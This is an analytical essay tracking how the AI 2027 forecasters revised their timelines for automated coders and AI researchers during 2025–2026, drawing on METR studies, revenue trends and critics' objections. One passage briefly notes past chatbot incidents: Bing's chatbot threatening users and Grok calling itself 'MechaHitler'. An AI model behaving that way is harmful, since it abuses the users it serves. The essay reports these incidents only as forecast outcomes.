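Uplift in AI research was the hardest item to score because nobody had measured it directly. The authors had lowered their estimate of uplift for early 2025, and a trial by METR had influenced Lifland's thinking.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on large projects they knew well. The programmers listed the tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

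This was strong evidence against trusting people's impressions of their own speed, but weaker evidence about AI companies. The programmers had years of experience with mature code held to high quality standards, and fewer than half had used the main AI coding tool before. A survey of Anthropic's technical staff later gave a median coding uplift of 2×, though Lifland and Kokotajlo noted that uplift in AI research as a whole would be much lower.

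METR (2026) published a follow-up twelve days after the scoring. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. Between 30% and 50% of participants had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the true speedup was probably larger. The results suggest that AI tools had improved, but do not show by how much.

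Steve Newman, who had earlier criticised the takeoff forecast, argued that the 65% headline figure was too generous. He considered uplift the most important part of the forecast because the intelligence explosion depends on it. Uplift stood at only 17%. In his view, the headline figure mostly reflected benchmark scores, data centre construction and similar measures, which are not directly related to what AI can do in the real world.

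Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% figure came mostly from the lower starting estimate, and that uplift had grown at close to the rate they expected. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a forecaster thinks AI makes research 10% faster and predicts 28% a year later. She then learns that the true figure was zero at the start and has risen to 13%. It has gained 3 of the 18 points she predicted if measured from her original 10%, which is 17% of the predicted pace, but 13 points if measured from zero, which is 72%.

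The reply is right that 17% is a misleading measure of speed, but Newman's concern about the level of uplift remains. The authors estimated that AI was helping research at the end of 2025 about as much as they had thought it was helping in April, so reality was roughly eight months behind the scenario on this measure. Both estimates were educated guesses, so the claim that uplift grew at the expected rate is also uncertain. The reply is stronger on Newman's other point, since revenue does reflect how useful customers find AI, and it was slightly ahead of the prediction.

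### The story's other predictions

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. As the scenario described, companies advertised agents that could book trips or order food, and few people used them. Coding agents did much better. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025. The scenario had also suggested that programmers would make especially heavy use of agents through Slack or Teams, but they did not. It had warned that AI could help people make biological weapons, and OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their official risk levels for such help.

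Some of these predictions were easy to get right. The scenario's description of companies training a model to follow a written specification was already true at publication, as the authors acknowledged. Others were so vague that they could hardly fail, such as the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently". The authors were also scoring their own predictions, though they did flag one possible failure. They had predicted that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction covered only behaviour that users had not encouraged, and users had partly encouraged Grok's.

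The scenario's most important error was about the race between companies, a part of the story Max Harms had questioned from the start. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the authors put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. This matters for the "slowdown" ending, because a company with a lead that small could not hold back for a few months without being overtaken, unless its competitors slowed down too.

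### How other forecasters did

For comparison, the group AI Digest asked 421 people around the start of 2025, most of them with some experience in AI, to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the survey results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
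| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters, like *AI 2027*, predicted scores that were too high on SWE-bench Verified. Their OSWorld predictions were too low, and *AI 2027*'s higher ones were closer. *AI 2027* was also much more accurate on revenue. However, it was written with a few more months of information and predicted one company's revenue, while the survey asked about three companies and gave an outdated starting figure.

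Survey respondents also predicted when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who expected this by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later, so a good score for 2025 is only weak evidence that a forecaster's longer-term dates are right.

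## Earlier dates again, April to December 2026

In April 2026, three months after their model had given later dates for coding automation, the authors began moving their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI, AI that is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved about a year and a half earlier.

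The main reason was that METR's time horizons were growing faster than the authors had assumed. METR had updated its tests, and new models such as Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, which moves his forecast a little over six months earlier at a four-month doubling time. Kokotajlo and colleagues also pointed to sales of Claude Code, which by early February was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, about five times its rate the previous September.

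The measurement of Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, however. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 completed some of METR's hardest. Understanding AI noted that METR's range for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at Kokotajlo's pace.

### August: uplift and revenue

Time horizons had two further weaknesses, which critics had already raised in 2025. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and people disagreed about how superexponential their growth would be. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

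The uplift method assumes that the useful part of uplift, the part above 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that this part was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The starting figure was uncertain. METR's follow-up trial suggested an uplift as low as 1.04, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in an April survey. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, starting from 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

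The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. The leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The authors extended that relationship and guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date. Their agreement is weaker support for that date than it sounds, because he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced their choices.

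His median for the Automated Coder moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Brendan Halstead gave his own forecast for the first time, choosing January 2029. The authors said that all their dates now assumed AI would develop as fast as technically feasible. Some of them had previously allowed for deliberate slowdowns and others had not, so the older dates are not fully comparable.

### METR's report on Anthropic

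The main evidence for the next, much larger change came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small METR team had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, including data on unreleased models.

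Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the central measurement, which used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised its staff.

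Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal results from unreleased models don't fit that account.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

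Readers can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR disclosed this and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is an informed judgement by people with unusual access, but the forecasts that followed depend heavily on it.

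Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In an August document, it stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the document's private version. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

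### From "twice as fast" to "five months ahead"

Five days later the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It estimated from METR's figures that AI was making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer, since a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and adding 80% of that to the normal pace of 1 gives about 1.7.

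This figure covers all AI progress. Computing power supplies about half of progress in *AI 2027*, so an overall speedup of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 2.4 in software research. The scenario's research uplift is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 5 in March 2027, so it passes 2.4 early in 2027. This roughly matches the authors' conclusion that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

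Researchers' own work has to speed up even more, as Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. She estimated that software research must go two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if labour and experiments matter equally, research speed grows only with the square root of labour. Labour would then have to be four to nine times as effective. Because the easiest discoveries are made first, she suggested that researchers might by now need to do about ten days' work each day.

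This was a sharp reversal for the authors, who had judged AI's help with research to be about eight months behind the scenario at the end of 2025. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. When something that unlikely seems to happen, either the model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high. The authors mostly blamed the model, but could not establish what was wrong with it.

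### The November forecast

All the update's authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), able to replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They also called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

They used several methods to date the SAR:

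| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7× speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste continues at a steady rate | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in software research uplift per ECI point continues | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks continues | Late 2027 |
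| Trend in staff's self-reported uplift continues | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least convincing. It comes from the few simulations that matched the new evidence, in a model that had predicted that evidence poorly. In those simulations, AI typically has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and progress accelerates further as AI automates more of the work. Adding the requirement that the speedup was 1.2 in May moved the predicted date later.

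Most of the other methods extend trends without including any further acceleration, so they could underestimate the pace of progress. Their agreement on 2027 is some evidence that the result does not depend on one formula. But most of them draw on METR's report or on Anthropic's own data, so a mistake about Anthropic would affect nearly all of them.

The table shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved from the scenario's publication onwards.

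| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| SAR | August 2026 | End of 2028 | – |
| SAR | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
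| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| TED-AI | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Lifland changed his mind the most. In August he expected an Automated Coder in 2030, but less than three months later he expected the harder SAR milestone in 2027.

### Objections to 2027

Karthik Tadepalli argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were reacting too strongly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but had since become less comfortable with that endorsement.

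One of his objections concerned how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute that Anthropic spends on experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute for experiments as they become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast if AI's help stays the same. Tadepalli expected experimental compute to be about as important as AI's help. If the two contributed equally to making progress 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would make it only about 1.4 times as fast.

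This is a serious challenge to the 1.7 figure. AI might still deserve part of the credit if it was the reason for the extra experiments. But a company can't keep increasing the share of its computing power that goes to experiments, so acceleration from this source should eventually stop.

Tadepalli also thought Anthropic's staff were greatly overestimating how much AI helped them. In informal Slack emoji polls, their reported uplift had reached 12x by October. He showed that even a 7x uplift would have the strange implication that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. If research speed grows with the square root of staff numbers, a company that loses 98% of its researchers still works at about a seventh of its old speed. Greenblatt had earlier doubted even a 4x speedup, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

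OpenAI had asked its own researchers about such a trade. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3. This comparison understates AI's total contribution because GPT-5.2 was already useful. OpenAI may also be getting less help from AI than Anthropic is. Tadepalli accepted that the true uplift was probably higher, though not by much.

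An uplift of 1.3 would also leave much of METR's measurement unexplained. In Greenblatt's model, it makes overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Doubling experimental compute as well brings that to about 1.4, which matches METR's estimate for all developers' models but is below its interval for Anthropic, which starts at 1.5. The weakness of the polls undermines the forecasting methods that use them more than it undermines the 1.7 figure, which came from METR's overall estimates. The authors had warned that self-reports might be too optimistic.

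Tadepalli also argued that Google DeepMind had returned to the frontier with its new Gemini models, although its research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. If AI help were decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have struggled to catch up.

The first objection he raised concerns the step from the SAR to TED-AI. METR studied the automation of AI research, and its findings can't show whether an automated researcher would soon master every other kind of expert work. Progress elsewhere might depend on data that is slow to collect, as sceptics of the takeoff forecast argued in 2025. This objection seems right, and it makes the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI less secure than the forecast for the SAR.

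Davidson, whose toy model the authors had used, made a similar distinction. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he updated strongly towards AI soon automating its own research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He thought a doubling of progress without a shortage of computing power counted against the most extreme bottleneck arguments, but that a shortage could still slow progress later.

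Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed down. He thought the updates went in the right direction, but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also reported that Dwarkesh Patel, a sceptic in 2025, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

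### The scenario's figures for the end of 2026

In August the authors estimated that progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65% in February. The scenario gives figures for the end of 2026, but only some are easy to check.

| Measure | *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | Ahead of the predicted path during 2026 |
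| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | $500 billion (OpenAI, October 2025) |
| Uplift in AI software research | 1.9× | No direct measurement |
| 80% time horizon | About three work weeks | No comparable measurement |

The revenue prediction looks strongest. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue had overtaken the scenario's figure since the February scoring. The valuation prediction is more demanding because it requires a fivefold rise on OpenAI's October 2025 figure in about 14 months.

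METR's 1.9 describes the pace of all progress at Anthropic, whatever the cause, while the scenario's 1.9 describes how much AI speeds up software research. The match therefore doesn't confirm the scenario's prediction. Research uplift has already passed the scenario's figure if the authors' estimate of 1.7 is correct, but is still well short of it if Tadepalli's lower estimate is closer.

Three work weeks is about 120 hours, far beyond the length at which METR's estimates had already become unreliable for Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

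### Alexander's own dates

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Alexander defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, with 2031 the most likely year.

Alexander wrote that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's current forecasts instead of the earlier dates in *AI 2027*, and sided with Lifland over Kokotajlo. In conversation he agreed more with Lifland's view of the world. Kokotajlo's dates also seemed to need a long argument for why scarce computing power would not slow algorithmic progress, and Alexander could not entirely follow that argument. His median for AI doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs was slightly later than Lifland's April median for TED-AI, even though TED-AI is the harder standard.

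Alexander also expected slower progress after AGI than the scenario shows. He gave a 25% chance that AI would surpass the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within a year of AGI, and a 50% chance that it would do so in less than four years. This fits his original description of *AI 2027* as a fast case. He called the speed of AI's self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, and doubted that anyone else knew it either. He thought self-improvement might "fizzle out completely" for lack of computing power, or become extremely fast.

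He thought AI would take longer to spread through the economy. His median estimate was ten years between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He therefore expected superhuman AI to arrive before ordinary workplaces had finished adopting human-level AI.

Alexander is not an author of the November update, and his June probabilities came before METR's report. Alexander had preferred Lifland's later dates, and Lifland has since moved his forecast to 2027, but this doesn't mean Alexander has done the same.
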